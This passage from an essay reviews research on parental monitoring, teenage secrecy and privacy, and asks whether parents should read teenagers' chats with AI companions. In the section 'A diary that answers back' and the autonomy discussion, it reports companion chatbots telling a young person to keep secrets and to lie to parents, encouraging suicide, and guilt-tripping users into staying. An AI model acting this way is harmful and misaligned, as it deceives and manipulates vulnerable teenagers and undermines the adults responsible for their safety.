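How parents ask probably matters too. Selçuk and colleagues measured psychological control, meaning guilt-tripping a child or turning cold when the child does something the parent dislikes. Teenagers who reported more of it at 13 felt more overcontrolled at 15, and those who felt overcontrolled disclosed less at 16. The combined effect was only about a hundredth of a standard deviation, so it hardly explains why teenagers disclose less. Ordinary questions did not make teenagers feel overcontrolled later, and teenagers whose parents asked more at 13 saw them as warmer at 15.

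*The Influence of Therapist Adherence on Multisystemic Therapy Treatment Outcome for Adolescents* also provides some evidence, from Western Australian families in an intensive treatment for teenagers with serious behaviour problems. Disclosure increased more where therapists followed the programme more closely, but parents' questions and rules showed no such link. Greater disclosure went with better behaviour. This suggests that adults can encourage disclosure even in troubled families. However, families who were already improving may have made it easier for therapists to stick to the programme, so the study isn't proof.

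### Whether snooping makes teenagers more secretive

Privacy invasion means a parent's snooping or prying as the teenager perceives it. Researchers measure it by asking teenagers whether their parents are "always nosing into my business" or butt into their private matters. They have not counted actual intrusions, such as searched bags or opened letters. The score therefore misses snooping that the teenager never discovers, such as a mother secretly reading her daughter's diary, but one clumsy question about a boyfriend might raise it.

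Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013), in *I still haven't found what I'm looking for*, gave the main evidence that prying backfires. They followed 497 Dutch families for three years, starting when the children were about 13. Where teenagers felt their privacy was invaded more, both mothers and fathers reported knowing less a year later. Teenagers who felt invaded became more secretive, which helped to explain the drop in mothers' knowledge but not in fathers'. Because the teenagers reported the prying and the parents reported their own knowledge, the result can't come simply from gloomy teenagers answering every question negatively.

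In *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this result came from the older method, which mixes differences between families with changes inside them. They surveyed 244 Dutch teenagers, aged almost 14 on average, three times at three-month intervals. With the older method they found, as Hawk and colleagues had, that teenagers who felt more invaded were slightly more secretive three months later (0.11 standard deviations). When they separated the two kinds of effect in the same data, that result disappeared. Instead, after a period in which teenagers had been more secretive than usual, they felt less invaded than usual.

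Secretive teenagers can feel more invaded even if extra secrecy leads to less invasion, as an invented example with three teenagers shows. Higher scores mean more secrecy or more invasion.

| Teenager | Secrecy in October | Invasion in January | Secrecy in April | Invasion in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Daan | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Lotte | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

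Each column compares the families. Lotte keeps the most secrets and feels the most invaded, Noor keeps the fewest and feels the least, and Daan is in between. A researcher who pooled the numbers would conclude that secrecy and prying go together, and might advise Lotte's parents to stop prying so that she'll open up.

Each row follows one family. Each teenager is 0.4 points more secretive in April than in October, and each feels 0.4 points less invaded in July than in January. Lotte's row contains no evidence that her secrecy leads to more prying. The difference between her and Noor must come from something else, such as years of mutual suspicion in Lotte's home. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

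The real data looked much like this. Between families, invasion and secrecy correlated at 0.65. Within families, one standard deviation of extra secrecy predicted 0.27 to 0.39 standard deviations less invasion three months later. The table doesn't show whether prying leads to secrecy within a family, which is the question that matters most to parents. Dietvorst and colleagues' estimate of that effect was also negative, but not reliably different from zero. They therefore found no sign that prying increases secrecy, and only weak evidence that it reduces it.

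Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that teenagers who hide more feel less invaded because secrecy helps them win some privacy and independence. Parents may respond to the secrecy by backing off. Or parents may behave exactly as before, and teenagers may mind less because they have hidden the important things. The study surveyed only teenagers, so it cannot separate these explanations. It was also small for such a demanding method, with only 183 teenagers answering the second and third questionnaires.

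Peng, Hawk and Wang (2023), in *Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Information Management among Chinese Adolescents*, then used the same newer method and found the opposite. They surveyed 289 Chinese teenagers, also between 13 and 14 on average at the start, every six months for a year. When teenagers felt that their parents were invading their privacy more than usual, they later disclosed less than usual and kept more secrets. Secrecy did not predict later feelings of invasion. This within-family result supports the original claim by Hawk and colleagues (Hawk worked on both studies), and it comes from a country where people might expect teenagers to accept more prying.

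So two studies of similar size and design contradict each other. Families in China and the Netherlands may differ, or the effect of prying may take more than three months to appear. The method also assumes that prying has the same effect in every family. If some teenagers respond to having their bags searched by hiding things and others by confessing, the average effect will depend on who is in the sample.

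Teenagers normally become somewhat more secretive as they get older. In *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, Lionetti and colleagues pooled 31 studies that followed young people for three months to seven years. The changes below are between the first and last measurements, in standard deviations.

| | Average change |
|---|---|
| Behavioural control | −0.40 |
| Parental knowledge | −0.25 |
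| Disclosure | −0.15 |
| Secrecy | +0.19 |
| Solicitation, according to parents | −0.24 |
| Solicitation, according to teenagers | no clear change |

All of these are small to moderate, the figure for secrecy comes from only six studies, and almost all participants lived in Western countries. Still, they give parents a useful baseline. A mother who looked through her son's room in September and finds him more secretive the next summer can't conclude that the search caused it, since the average boy would have become a little more secretive anyway. His silence by itself isn't a sign that something is wrong, either. The last two rows show that parents think they ask less as their children grow up, but the children don't notice any difference.

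### How far to trust each claim

*Monitoring probably does not protect teenagers only through what parents learn from it.* Lippold and colleagues found a direct effect on substance use with well-timed measurements, and there are sensible explanations for such an effect. However, the figure of 6% to 34% is far too unreliable to support the claim that two-thirds of the benefit of watching a teenager comes from the watching itself. Any direct benefit may be limited to open rules and questions, because those are what the researchers measured.

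The claim that parents cannot bring about disclosure is mostly right about rules but probably wrong about asking questions. Studies have repeatedly found that rules do not make teenagers more forthcoming, although they may slightly reduce delinquency. Asking seems to help a little, especially over days or weeks, and the long-term studies that found no effect were poorly suited to detecting a small one. It would therefore be a mistake to tell parents that questions are useless, but there is no good evidence that questions bring out the things a teenager most wants to hide.

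It is plausible but unproven that snooping backfires. Teenagers who feel spied on are more secretive than other teenagers, but a Chinese study and a Dutch study disagree on whether prying makes a particular teenager more secretive. The case against snooping also rests partly on how much parents know. Hawk and colleagues found that the parents whose children felt most invaded knew less a year later.

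## Autonomy, privacy and the limits of parental authority

Evidence about the effects of monitoring can't settle who is entitled to know what. A teenager could reasonably object to snooping even if it were harmless, and a parent could still be entitled to know that a child was in danger even if snooping always backfired. Opponents of parental oversight often appeal to teenagers' autonomy, but psychologists use the word in two senses, and oversight threatens autonomy in one sense much more than in the other.

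### Two meanings of autonomy

In the older sense, autonomy means independence, which is deciding and acting without relying on other people, especially parents. This idea owes much to the psychoanalyst Peter Blos, who thought teenagers had to give up their childhood dependence on their parents' approval. In self-determination theory, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's theory of motivation, autonomy means acting from reasons one endorses. Its opposite is acting under pressure, which can come from other people or from one's own guilt and shame.

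A person can be independent without acting on their own reasons, or vice versa. A 15-year-old who agrees that her companion app should shut off at eleven, because she keeps falling asleep in class, has lost some independence but is still acting on her own reasons. A boy whose father tells him he is old enough to sort out his own problems may have plenty of independence that he doesn't want.

*On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning*, by Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues, reports a survey of 707 Belgians, mostly teenagers. Participants rated who decided on a range of issues, from their parents alone to themselves alone, and gave their reasons for deciding some matters themselves and leaving others to their parents. How much they decided alone had little to do with those reasons. Once the researchers took the reasons into account, deciding alone was associated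 with more problem behaviour (standardised coefficient 0.33) but not with greater well-being. Those who willingly relied on their parents reported greater well-being (0.29) and less problem behaviour (−0.18). Those who acted under pressure tended to do worse, whether they were deciding for themselves or following their parents.

*Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024) reports a similar pattern among 573 Chinese 16-year-olds. Willing reliance on parents predicted well-being (0.26), but how much they decided alone did not (−0.02). In a study that followed 309 adolescents from 13 to 17, those who were already emotionally very independent of their parents at 13 had more stress and deviant behaviour than those who became independent gradually, which suggests that early independence isn't a sign of maturity.

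This evidence counts against assuming that every loss of independence harms a teenager. It does not prove that willing reliance on parents makes teenagers happier, since happy teenagers may view their parents' wishes more kindly.

Parents can therefore oversee a teenager without undermining her autonomy in the second sense, as long as she understands and accepts their reasons. *A Self-Determination Theory Perspective on Parenting* (Joussemet, Landry and Koestner, 2008) distinguishes supporting autonomy from being permissive, so parents can set firm rules and still support autonomy. According to *Trajectories of Individuating and Relating Autonomy in Adolescence*, a study of Taiwanese teenagers, parents can help by giving reasons, acknowledging the teenager's view and sharing decisions.

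Teenagers cannot endorse secret monitoring, because they don't know about it. They may not endorse open monitoring either. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) argue that children differ in whether they experience the same practice as supportive or controlling, so parents can't judge a rule without finding out how their own child sees it.

The distinction also applies to how teenagers use AI companions. A teenager who consults ChatGPT because she finds its advice useful is acting autonomously, but she may not be if she keeps chatting with a companion character because it sounds hurt whenever she tries to leave.

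### Privacy, secrecy and lying

Privacy is control over who knows about one's life, and secrecy is one way of getting it. A girl whose parents never open her phone has privacy even if she has nothing to hide. If they read all her messages, she could still keep a secret by not writing it down.

In *How Do Adolescents Manage Information in the Relationship with Their Parents?*, Baudat, Mantzouranis and colleagues (2022) also distinguish secrecy from not mentioning something, which takes no deliberate effort, and from lying, which means giving false information to deceive. The girl who wrote to ChatGPT late at night about her quarrel with a friend hasn't kept a secret from her mother if the subject never comes up at home. If her mother asks what is wrong and she deliberately leaves out the quarrel, she is keeping a secret. If she says she went straight to sleep, she is lying.

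Baudat and colleagues sorted 332 Swiss teenagers, aged 15 on average, into three groups by how they handled information: communicators (36%), reserved (37%) and deceptive (27%). Problem drinking was more likely in the deceptive group, so silence alone is a poor warning sign. Teenagers in the deceptive group also described their parents as the least involved.

Rote and Smetana, in *Acceptability of Information Management Strategies*, asked 174 American families with teenagers averaging almost 16 years old how acceptable it was for teenagers to withhold information from their parents. Telling parents only if they asked was the most acceptable, followed by avoiding the topic, leaving out details and, lastly, lying. Both parents and teenagers were more accepting of withholding information about personal matters than about risks to the teenager. Teenagers who accepted lying, omission or avoidance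 had worse relationships with their parents a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how often they did these things. Privacy thus allows teenagers to leave things unsaid, but few people think it justifies deceiving a parent about a danger.

### Which matters teenagers accept as a parent's business

Social domain theory is an influential account of where people think a parent's authority ends. Psychologists such as Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana divide the matters that parents might regulate into four domains:

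- Moral matters affect other people's welfare, rights or fair treatment, such as spreading a cruel rumour.
- Conventional matters are customs that could have been different, such as calling adults by their titles.
- Prudential matters affect the teenager's own health and safety, such as drinking.
- Personal matters are the teenager's own preferences and private affairs, such as clothes, music and how to spend an allowance.

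*Parenting and Adolescent Information Management from the Social-Cognitive Domain Theory Perspective* (Smetana, Campione-Barr and Tilton-Weaver, 2024) treats moral, conventional and prudential matters as open to parents' regulation and personal matters as the teenager's own. Many matters fall into several domains at once. Parents and teenagers disagree most about these "multifaceted" matters, because teenagers tend to see them as personal, while parents tend to see them as conventional or prudential.

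Authority to make rules also differs from a right to know, since parents can use what they learn to help as well as to control. In *Beliefs About Parents' Right to Know*, Rote and Smetana asked families how far parents had a right to know about various activities, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Six months later, the teenagers reported what they told their parents about each activity they engaged in. The last column gives the average share of these activities that they avoided discussing, described incompletely or lied about.

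| Type of activity | Examples | Teenagers' rating | Parents' rating | Share concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudential | Smoking, drinking | 3.96 | 4.82 | 59% |
| Multifaceted | Missing curfew, websites visited | 3.10 | 4.07 | 41% |
| Personal | Free time, spending money | 3.12 | 3.62 | 29% |
| Romantic | Dating, physical intimacy | 2.76 | 3.73 | 56% |

Parents claimed more of a right to know than teenagers granted them in every category, but teenagers still granted a good deal, especially about risky activities. However, they also concealed those activities most. Earlier research suggests that teenagers hide personal matters because they consider them private, and risky ones because they fear disapproval or punishment. A teenager may therefore agree that her parents should know about her drinking and still not tell them.

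Parents' ratings were almost unrelated to those of teenagers in the same family (the overall correlation was 0.09), so what a mother thinks she is entitled to know is a poor guide to what her child thinks. The families were mostly white and middle-class, and the questions covered teenagers' activities, not whether parents could read what they had written. The item closest to a chat with an AI companion was "websites visited", but a teenager who accepts that her parents should know which sites she visits may still object to their reading everything she types there.

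The personal domain grows with age. People tend to treat health as a prudential matter in childhood and a personal one in adulthood, and parents hand over control more slowly than teenagers want. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* suggests that younger adolescents may be more open about personal matters than older ones. So a 13-year-old may mind a parent knowing about a private worry less than a 17-year-old would.

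Teenagers in non-Western societies also want a personal domain. *High school and university students' reasoning about decision-making autonomy and parental authority* (Kuyel and Acar, 2025) lists studies that found conflicts over personal matters in China, Japan, India, Brazil, Iran and Türkiye, and among Arab refugees in Jordan. But its boundaries differ between societies, and girls in non-Western societies are less likely than boys to resist interference.

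Kuyel and Acar's study shows why obedience is a poor measure of legitimacy. They gave 138 Turkish students, aged almost 20 on average, stories about a mother who opposed her adult child's marriage to a non-Muslim or plan to get a tattoo. The students sided with the mother more often when she threatened to declare that her child had violated her rights as a mother in the eyes of God than when she only gave advice. Yet they regarded the threat as psychological control. In self-determination theory, a child who gives in to such a threat is acting under pressure.

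Parents seem to gain more legitimacy when they explain their rules. *Parenting Styles and Parent–Adolescent Relationships* reports that teenagers were more likely to accept the authority of parents who combined firm rules with responsiveness, and attributes this to reasoning and continual renegotiation.

One objection to domain theory is that people don't agree on which domain a matter belongs to. Darling, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Social Cognitive Domains “Real”?*, asked 130 American college students to sort 64 issues into six categories. The students disagreed about many of the issues, including "friends adults don't approve of". The study may have exaggerated the disagreement, because students had to choose one category for each issue and the list had no moral category. But a company that sorted topics into domains to decide what parents may see would run into the same problem.

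### Evolving capacities and the parent's claim

Domain theorists describe what people consider legitimate, and people can be wrong about that. Lawyers and ethicists often start instead from the idea of evolving capacities in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989). Article 5 recognises parents' responsibilities, rights and duties to guide a child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". As children become able to understand a matter and its consequences, parents should decide less and advise more. Article 16 protects children against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy and correspondence.

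The UN committee that oversees the Convention applied these principles to digital life in General Comment 25 (2021). It wrote that parents' monitoring "should be proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities". It also warned that careless use of monitoring technology could stop a child from reaching a helpline or looking up something sensitive. The comment is guidance for governments, and a child can't simply enforce it against a parent. The United States, where many of the companies that make AI companions are based, has not ratified the Convention.

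A teenager's capacity to make a decision also depends on what the decision is and when she makes it. A 14-year-old may judge her friends well but misjudge how much vodka she can tolerate, and a sensible 17-year-old may not think clearly while depressed. Companies rarely know these things about a user, so they have to rely on age.

Parents' claim to authority rests partly on their children's immaturity, but also on their responsibility for their children and the fact that they must deal with the consequences if something goes wrong. They usually know things that a chatbot doesn't, such as a grandmother's death, and they have values that they may legitimately try to pass on. American courts have recognised a parent's right to direct a child's upbringing since the 1920s.

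But a parent can have a claim to decide without a claim to know, or the reverse. A mother can ban phones from the bedroom after eleven without reading her son's messages. She may also need to know that his classmates are bullying him without being entitled to decide how he responds.

### Six chats

The claims below concern what a parent may learn about a teenager's chat with an AI companion. They are judgements based on these ideas, not research findings.

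| Chat | Domain | What a 13-year-old may claim | What a 17-year-old may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarrel with a friend | Personal, partly moral | Privacy for her words, though parents may ask about the friendship | Privacy for the quarrel as well |
| A crush | Personal, sometimes prudential | Privacy for her feelings, but not for plans to meet someone her parents don't know | Privacy unless there is coercion or exploitation |
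| Questions about sexual orientation | Personal | Privacy for her words and the topic | The same |
| Alcohol | Prudential | Privacy for general questions, but not for her own drinking | Privacy except about dangerous drinking |
| Disordered eating | Prudential and personal | Privacy for her words, but not for signs of illness | The first chance to seek help herself, unless the danger is urgent |
| A suicide plan | Prudential | Privacy for everything unrelated to the danger | The same, with more say in who learns of it and how |

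The quarrel is a harder case than it looks because it has a moral side. The friend broke a confidence, and the girl may be treating her unfairly in return. Under domain theory, parents have authority over how their children treat other people. Applied literally, this would let them inspect almost any conversation about a friend, including what the friend had said in confidence. Under the principle of evolving capacities, reading the chat would be disproportionate, because most 13-year-olds can handle an ordinary quarrel. In self-determination theory, the girl loses nothing by asking her mother for advice if she wants it.

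Rote and Smetana's ratings show that teenagers guard romantic matters most closely, and parents claimed a greater right to know about girls' romances than boys'. The idea of evolving capacities doesn't justify that difference, although parents may reply that girls face greater risks. The facts can also change which domain a matter belongs to. A 13-year-old's crush on a classmate is personal, but if the "classmate" is a 25-year-old she met online, her safety is at stake. Explaining this to her may not be enough to make her tell her parents. In the same study, believing that parents had a right to know reduced concealment less for romantic matters than for multifaceted ones.

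*Questions about sexual orientation* divide the theories most sharply. Teenagers usually see their orientation as part of their identity, while some parents see it as a matter of religion or convention. Domain theorists can explain this conflict but can't say who is right. In self-determination theory, a teenager is autonomous if she endorses the way she lives, so a religious teenager is autonomous when she follows her family's teaching willingly, but not when she follows it out of fear. The rights-based case for privacy is strong at both ages, because a 13-year-old needs no special maturity to wonder about her feelings, and nobody can undo a disclosure that leads her family to reject her. Sexual content or contact with an adult would raise separate safety questions.

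Parents and teenagers largely agree that parents have a right to know about alcohol use, but they disagree about how far that right extends. In *Late adolescents’ own and assumed parental preferences towards health-care related confidentiality*, young Belgians wanted doctors to keep a patient's drunkenness confidential, though they felt more strongly about keeping a sexually transmitted disease confidential. They expected their parents to want to know about both. A 17-year-old who asks an AI companion how to help a friend who has passed out is behaving responsibly, and she may not ask if she expects her parents to read the question. The law also affects how much oversight is proportionate, since at 17 she can legally buy beer in Germany but not in the United States. Her reasons for staying sober matter too, according to self-determination theory, because if she avoids alcohol only out of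 fear of punishment, she may drink once nobody can catch her.

Both theories are hard to apply to disordered eating. Domain theorists count control over one's own body as personal and harm to one's health as prudential, and skipping meals involves both. Darling and colleagues cite earlier work in which college students rated lifestyle changes much like personal matters, even when the changes served a medical purpose. A teenager may also sincerely say that she has chosen to eat so little, which seems to satisfy the test of endorsed reasons. A defender of self-determination theory could answer that shame is driving her, so she is acting under internal pressure. Evolving capacities may be the better guide, as long as nobody equates capacity with age. A 17-year-old who reasons well about everything else may be unable to judge how ill she is. She has a stronger claim than a 13-year-old to approach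 a parent or doctor herself, but that claim weakens as the danger grows.

The theories differ least over suicide plans, meaning an intention with a method or a time, not a passing remark about wanting to disappear. No reasonable account of privacy lets a teenager of either age keep such a plan from everyone who could help. The theories can still disagree about whom to tell. Parents are normally the obvious people, but a girl may be planning to kill herself because of what her father does to her, and then another adult has to be told first. Whoever steps in needs to know about the plan and how urgent it is, but not about unrelated conversations, such as what she wrote the week before about a boy in her chemistry class.

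## Should parents read the chats? The argument from disclosure

People who oppose giving parents a teenager's chat logs can draw on both the family research and the case for privacy. Their argument has four premises:

1. Parents protect teenagers partly through what they know about them.
2. Parents know mainly what their teenagers tell them.
3. Unwelcome surveillance makes teenagers tell their parents less.
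4. A chat with an AI companion resembles private talk, so most teenagers would not want their parents to read it.

They conclude that companies should design AI companions to encourage teenagers to talk to their parents, and should not hand parents the logs.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that parents would lose more by hearing less from their teenagers than they would gain by reading the chats. But a father who has the full transcript might not mind that his daughter has gone quiet at dinner.

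### What parents do with what they know

Informing a parent protects a teenager only if the parent responds sensibly. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 American parents who paid for MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's messages, searches and social media and alerts the parent to signs of suicide risk. The children were 14 on average. After an alert, parents most often told the child that they loved them and tried to find out more. About three-quarters asked directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third removed or locked up things the child could use to hurt themselves. Few punished the child, though nearly a third restricted the child's phone, which a teenager may well experience as a punishment.

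These are parents' accounts of their own behaviour, and parents who volunteer for such a study are probably more attentive than most. Some of the experts Yu and colleagues interviewed expected other parents to overreact. The first premise is still reasonable if whoever tells a parent about a danger also helps them respond to it.

A supporter of log access could reply that the mere chance of being read is a deterrent. If his mother could read the chats, a boy might not ask a companion for sexual role-play, but he also might not ask what to do about a friend who has taken too many pills. His mother has no way to discourage only the first request.

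### What reaches parents now

The studies behind the second premise asked about friends, whereabouts and free time, not chatbots. But parents do seem to know fairly little about their children's use of AI. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. Most of the rest, about three in ten parents, didn't know. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) found a similar gap in American and Australian families, where 38% of children and 27% of parents reported that the child had used generative AI in the past week.

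To study which uses parents notice, Berkane and colleagues collected over three million posts from six parenting forums and two teenage forums on Reddit between January 2023 and July 2026. A language model picked out 1,628 that mentioned a companion app or described a young person using AI for company, support, role-play or sex. Of these, 1,489 came from the teenage forums and 139 from the parenting ones. A second model sorted the posts into categories, and the researchers checked its work against 100 posts they had labelled by hand.

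| What the post discussed | Teenage forums | Parenting forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the gaps to what parents can see from outside the conversation. Some uses leave signs outside the chat, such as a teenager being awake at two in the morning, which would explain why parents mention dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Others, such as sexual messages, stand out when a parent looks through the chat. Emotional support usually isn't visible in either way. A mother who skimmed her daughter's chat about a quarrel would see a conversation about a friend among messages about chemistry homework.

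Parents' responses to AI companions fit this explanation. In the parenting forums, 39% of posts described restricting a child's access and 37% described checking up on the child, mostly by reading chat logs. Talking to the child about AI came up in 32% of posts, and using it together in only 3%.

The explanation is plausible, but there are others. Parents tend to post on these forums after a shock, such as finding sexual messages on a child's phone, and few would post because a chatbot gave their son decent advice. The parents were also writing about children of any age, and a sexual chatbot is more alarming at 9 than at 16. Part of the widest gap seems to be a difference of opinion, since teenagers often discussed romantic or sexual use but seldom called it a risk. Only seven of the parents' posts (5%) mention emotional support as a benefit, and the model's labels for that category matched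 the human coders' only moderately well. To find out what parents miss, researchers would have to question parents and teenagers from the same families.

Even if Berkane and colleagues are right, their finding doesn't settle whether parents should have the logs. A parent could learn about the quarrel by reading every line or from a good summary. The second premise describes families without a transcript, and it might not hold for anything a teenager types if parents had full access to the logs.

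However, a log covers only one product, so a teenager who knows about it can open another app. One parent in the Reddit posts knew that her child was deleting chats. Parents can also misread a log. The mother of the 15-year-old who wrote to ChatGPT about her quarrel could read every harsh word on Sunday without learning that the girls had made up on Saturday.

### Teenagers in the most danger

Some teenagers tell their parents nothing because they are in trouble. Burke and colleagues cite earlier research in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts had never told a parent. In their own survey, 32% of parents first learned from an MMGuardian alert that their child might be at risk. If these parents had relied on disclosure alone, they would have found out later or not at all.

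This is a serious objection to leaving everything to the teenager, but it supports alerts much more than it supports reading logs. The parents in the survey learned of the message from software, not from browsing their child's phone, and about seven in ten looked at the alert within five minutes. A parent who reads the chats once a week could see such a message six days late.

Alerts have drawbacks too. MMGuardian's developers deliberately made the software very sensitive, so it also flags slang and messages about other people. The parents had received an average of 15 suicide alerts each. No outside researchers have tested how accurate the alerts are. About a quarter of parents thought the latest alert had damaged their child's trust in them, although 72% thought it had brought them closer. Burke and colleagues did not ask the children, and they left out parents who weren't at all worried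 by the alert, so they may have missed many of the families for whom the alert was only an intrusion.

### Whether reading chats would reduce telling

The family studies don't settle whether snooping makes a particular teenager more secretive. Research on digital tracking is somewhat encouraging for supporters of log access. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) surveyed 525 Dutch pairs of a parent and a child aged 11 to 18. Of the parents, 96% checked their child's school performance online, 90% looked at their child's bank account and 66% tracked their child's location.

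Teenagers whose parents tracked them more often were not reliably more anxious or depressed, and they did not feel more frustrated in their need for autonomy. Most accepted being tracked, though about a quarter objected to location tracking. Parents who tracked more often tended to be more overprotective.

This result counts against the view that all digital oversight harms teenagers, but it is weak evidence about parents reading chat logs. The survey didn't cover phone use or messages, and Boele and colleagues suggest that teenagers may regard phone use as more private than grades or money. Their main analysis also used answers from a single point in time, and they did not report on disclosure, so the study can't show whether tracked teenagers later tell their parents less.

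Young people seem to object more to apps that control their phones. *A matter of child monitoring* analyses 736 reviews that users aged 8 to 19 wrote of 37 online safety apps on Google Play. These users gave much lower ratings than parents did, and complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and harmed their relationships with their parents. Angry users are more likely to write reviews, so we can't judge from these how common such harm is. *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?*, a review of 40 studies, found both good and bad outcomes.

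Most of this research concerns products built to restrict and monitor children. *Protection or punishment?* (2021) cites a review of 75 parental control apps that found restriction and monitoring were the most common approaches. It also describes exceptions, such as FamiLync, which parents and children use to learn about digital media together. Poor results for the typical app therefore don't rule out better results for a tool that families use openly.

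It is possible to work out how much disclosure parents could afford to lose. If the things a teenager stops telling her parents don't appear in her chats either, then:

*change in what parents learn = new things found in the logs − (things she used to tell them × the share she stops telling)*

Suppose a teenager tells her parents 40 things a month that they would want to know, and her chats contain 10 more. If her parents read the chats, they learn more overall as long as she withholds less than a quarter of what she used to tell them. If she also moves half of those 10 confidences to another app, the threshold falls to an eighth. These numbers are invented, and no study cited here measures the real ones for AI companions. The calculation also counts a missed curfew and a suicide plan as one item each. For a teenager in serious danger, one item could matter more than the other 49, which is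 another reason to treat emergencies separately from everyday access.

### A diary that answers back

The fourth premise compares a chat with private talk, and the comparison has some merit. Parents and experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed described an AI companion as a kind of "interactive diary" in which a teenager could try out words for what she felt. Most parents would hesitate to read their child's diary.

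But unlike a diary, a companion can give bad advice. In one of the chats Yu and colleagues showed participants, the character told a young person "Don't tell anyone" during a romantic scene, and in another it encouraged lying to parents. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* reports that most of the therapy chatbots tested avoided plainly harmful statements but handled severe mental health problems poorly. The teenagers most drawn to a companion may also be the ones it could hurt most. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents preferred a chatbot with a warm, relational style more strongly than parents did, and this style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

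So a better comparison may be a stranger who is always available. If a 13-year-old were exchanging messages every night with an adult her parents had never met, few people would tell them to respect her privacy and wait for her to tell them about it.

However, the case for inspecting the chatbot's replies is much stronger than the case for reading what the teenager wrote. The company is responsible for the replies and can check and correct them across millions of conversations, whereas a parent who finds a dangerous reply can only react after the teenager has seen it. The company could tell a parent that its chatbot had produced sexual content, and how it had responded, without revealing anything the teenager wrote.

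This reply depends on companies doing the checking, and they have commercial reasons not to look too hard. Sometimes parents have found the harm themselves. One parent in the Reddit posts found messages encouraging suicide in her daughter's chat history. Independent testing would protect teenagers better than asking every family to inspect the product at home, but a parent whose child has come to serious harm has a strong claim to see what the chatbot wrote.

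### When a chatbot takes a parent's place

Even a harmless companion could undermine the argument if teenagers confide in it instead of their parents, because a company that kept the chats private would then be protecting something that reduces disclosure. Some teenagers describe doing this. One post, which Berkane and colleagues paraphrased so that nobody could trace the writer, reads "I don't tell my parents or my friends anything, only ChatGPT". Around 9% of posts in both kinds of forum mentioned AI replacing human contact, and parents worried mainly about losing their own conversations with the child.

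For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Among these users, 63% had told nobody about it, 28% had told a friend and 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

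McBain and colleagues asked whether users had told anyone about using the chatbot, not whether they had told anyone about the problem, so the 63% should be read with caution. A girl may talk to her mother for an hour about her panic attacks and never mention ChatGPT. Young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot as well (28%, against 19% overall), which is evidence against the idea that chatbots simply replace people. They may have had greater needs and looked for help in more places. Only about 100 of the users were under 18, so the figures for teenagers are rough.

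The clearest evidence that young people turn to chatbots before adults is about homework. Prothero (2026) reports in *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* that nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds in Common Sense Media's latest survey would ask a chatbot for help with schoolwork before an adult. How they seek help with homework is a poor guide to what they do with personal problems, and no study described here has followed teenagers over time to see whether those who start confiding in a chatbot then confide less in their parents.

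If displacement does happen, reading the logs would restore some of the parents' knowledge, but it wouldn't replace the lost conversations. Parents could start more of those conversations themselves. Liu, Wang and Yip (2026), cited by Berkane and colleagues, found that only about a fifth of parents had talked to their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. In the Pew survey, about four in ten had never discussed chatbots with their teenager. Teenagers also have a reason to keep quiet. McClain and colleagues found that only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot, so a teenager who tells a parent how much it helps may no longer be allowed to use it.

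### Five questions to ask of any design

The argument from disclosure is a good reason to keep ordinary chats private, though it is weaker for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old. It does not justify hiding serious danger from parents.

Many parents seem to want something between full access and none. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 12 simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. Twenty parents wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and 8 wanted summaries; some chose more than one. The researchers had picked exchanges likely to worry parents, which may have increased the demand for all three, and they did not interview any children.

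Five questions help in judging the many possible designs between full access and none.

1. Does the teenager know what the product shares? According to *Assessing parent privacy awareness and coping appraisals*, many parental control apps hide the fact that they are running, and some intercept messages or take screenshots without the user's knowledge. A teenager who discovers hidden oversight has reason to doubt everything else her parents have told her. British 14- to 18-year-olds whose views appear in *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* were concerned about their personal information, and the researchers recommended that chatbots explain their privacy arrangements clearly. A good test is whether the girl with the quarrel could tell, before she starts typing, which parts her mother will see. It would be better still if she could open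 the same report as her mother.

2. Does the parent see content or only a pattern? A pattern might be the hours of use, or the fact that a teenager has been chatting after midnight. It can reveal heavy use without exposing what she wrote. The distinction blurs when a report lists topics, because the words "sexual orientation" in a weekly summary may give away the one thing a boy wanted to keep to himself. Patterns also miss a lot, since a short chat at four in the afternoon can be more worrying than three hours of role-play.

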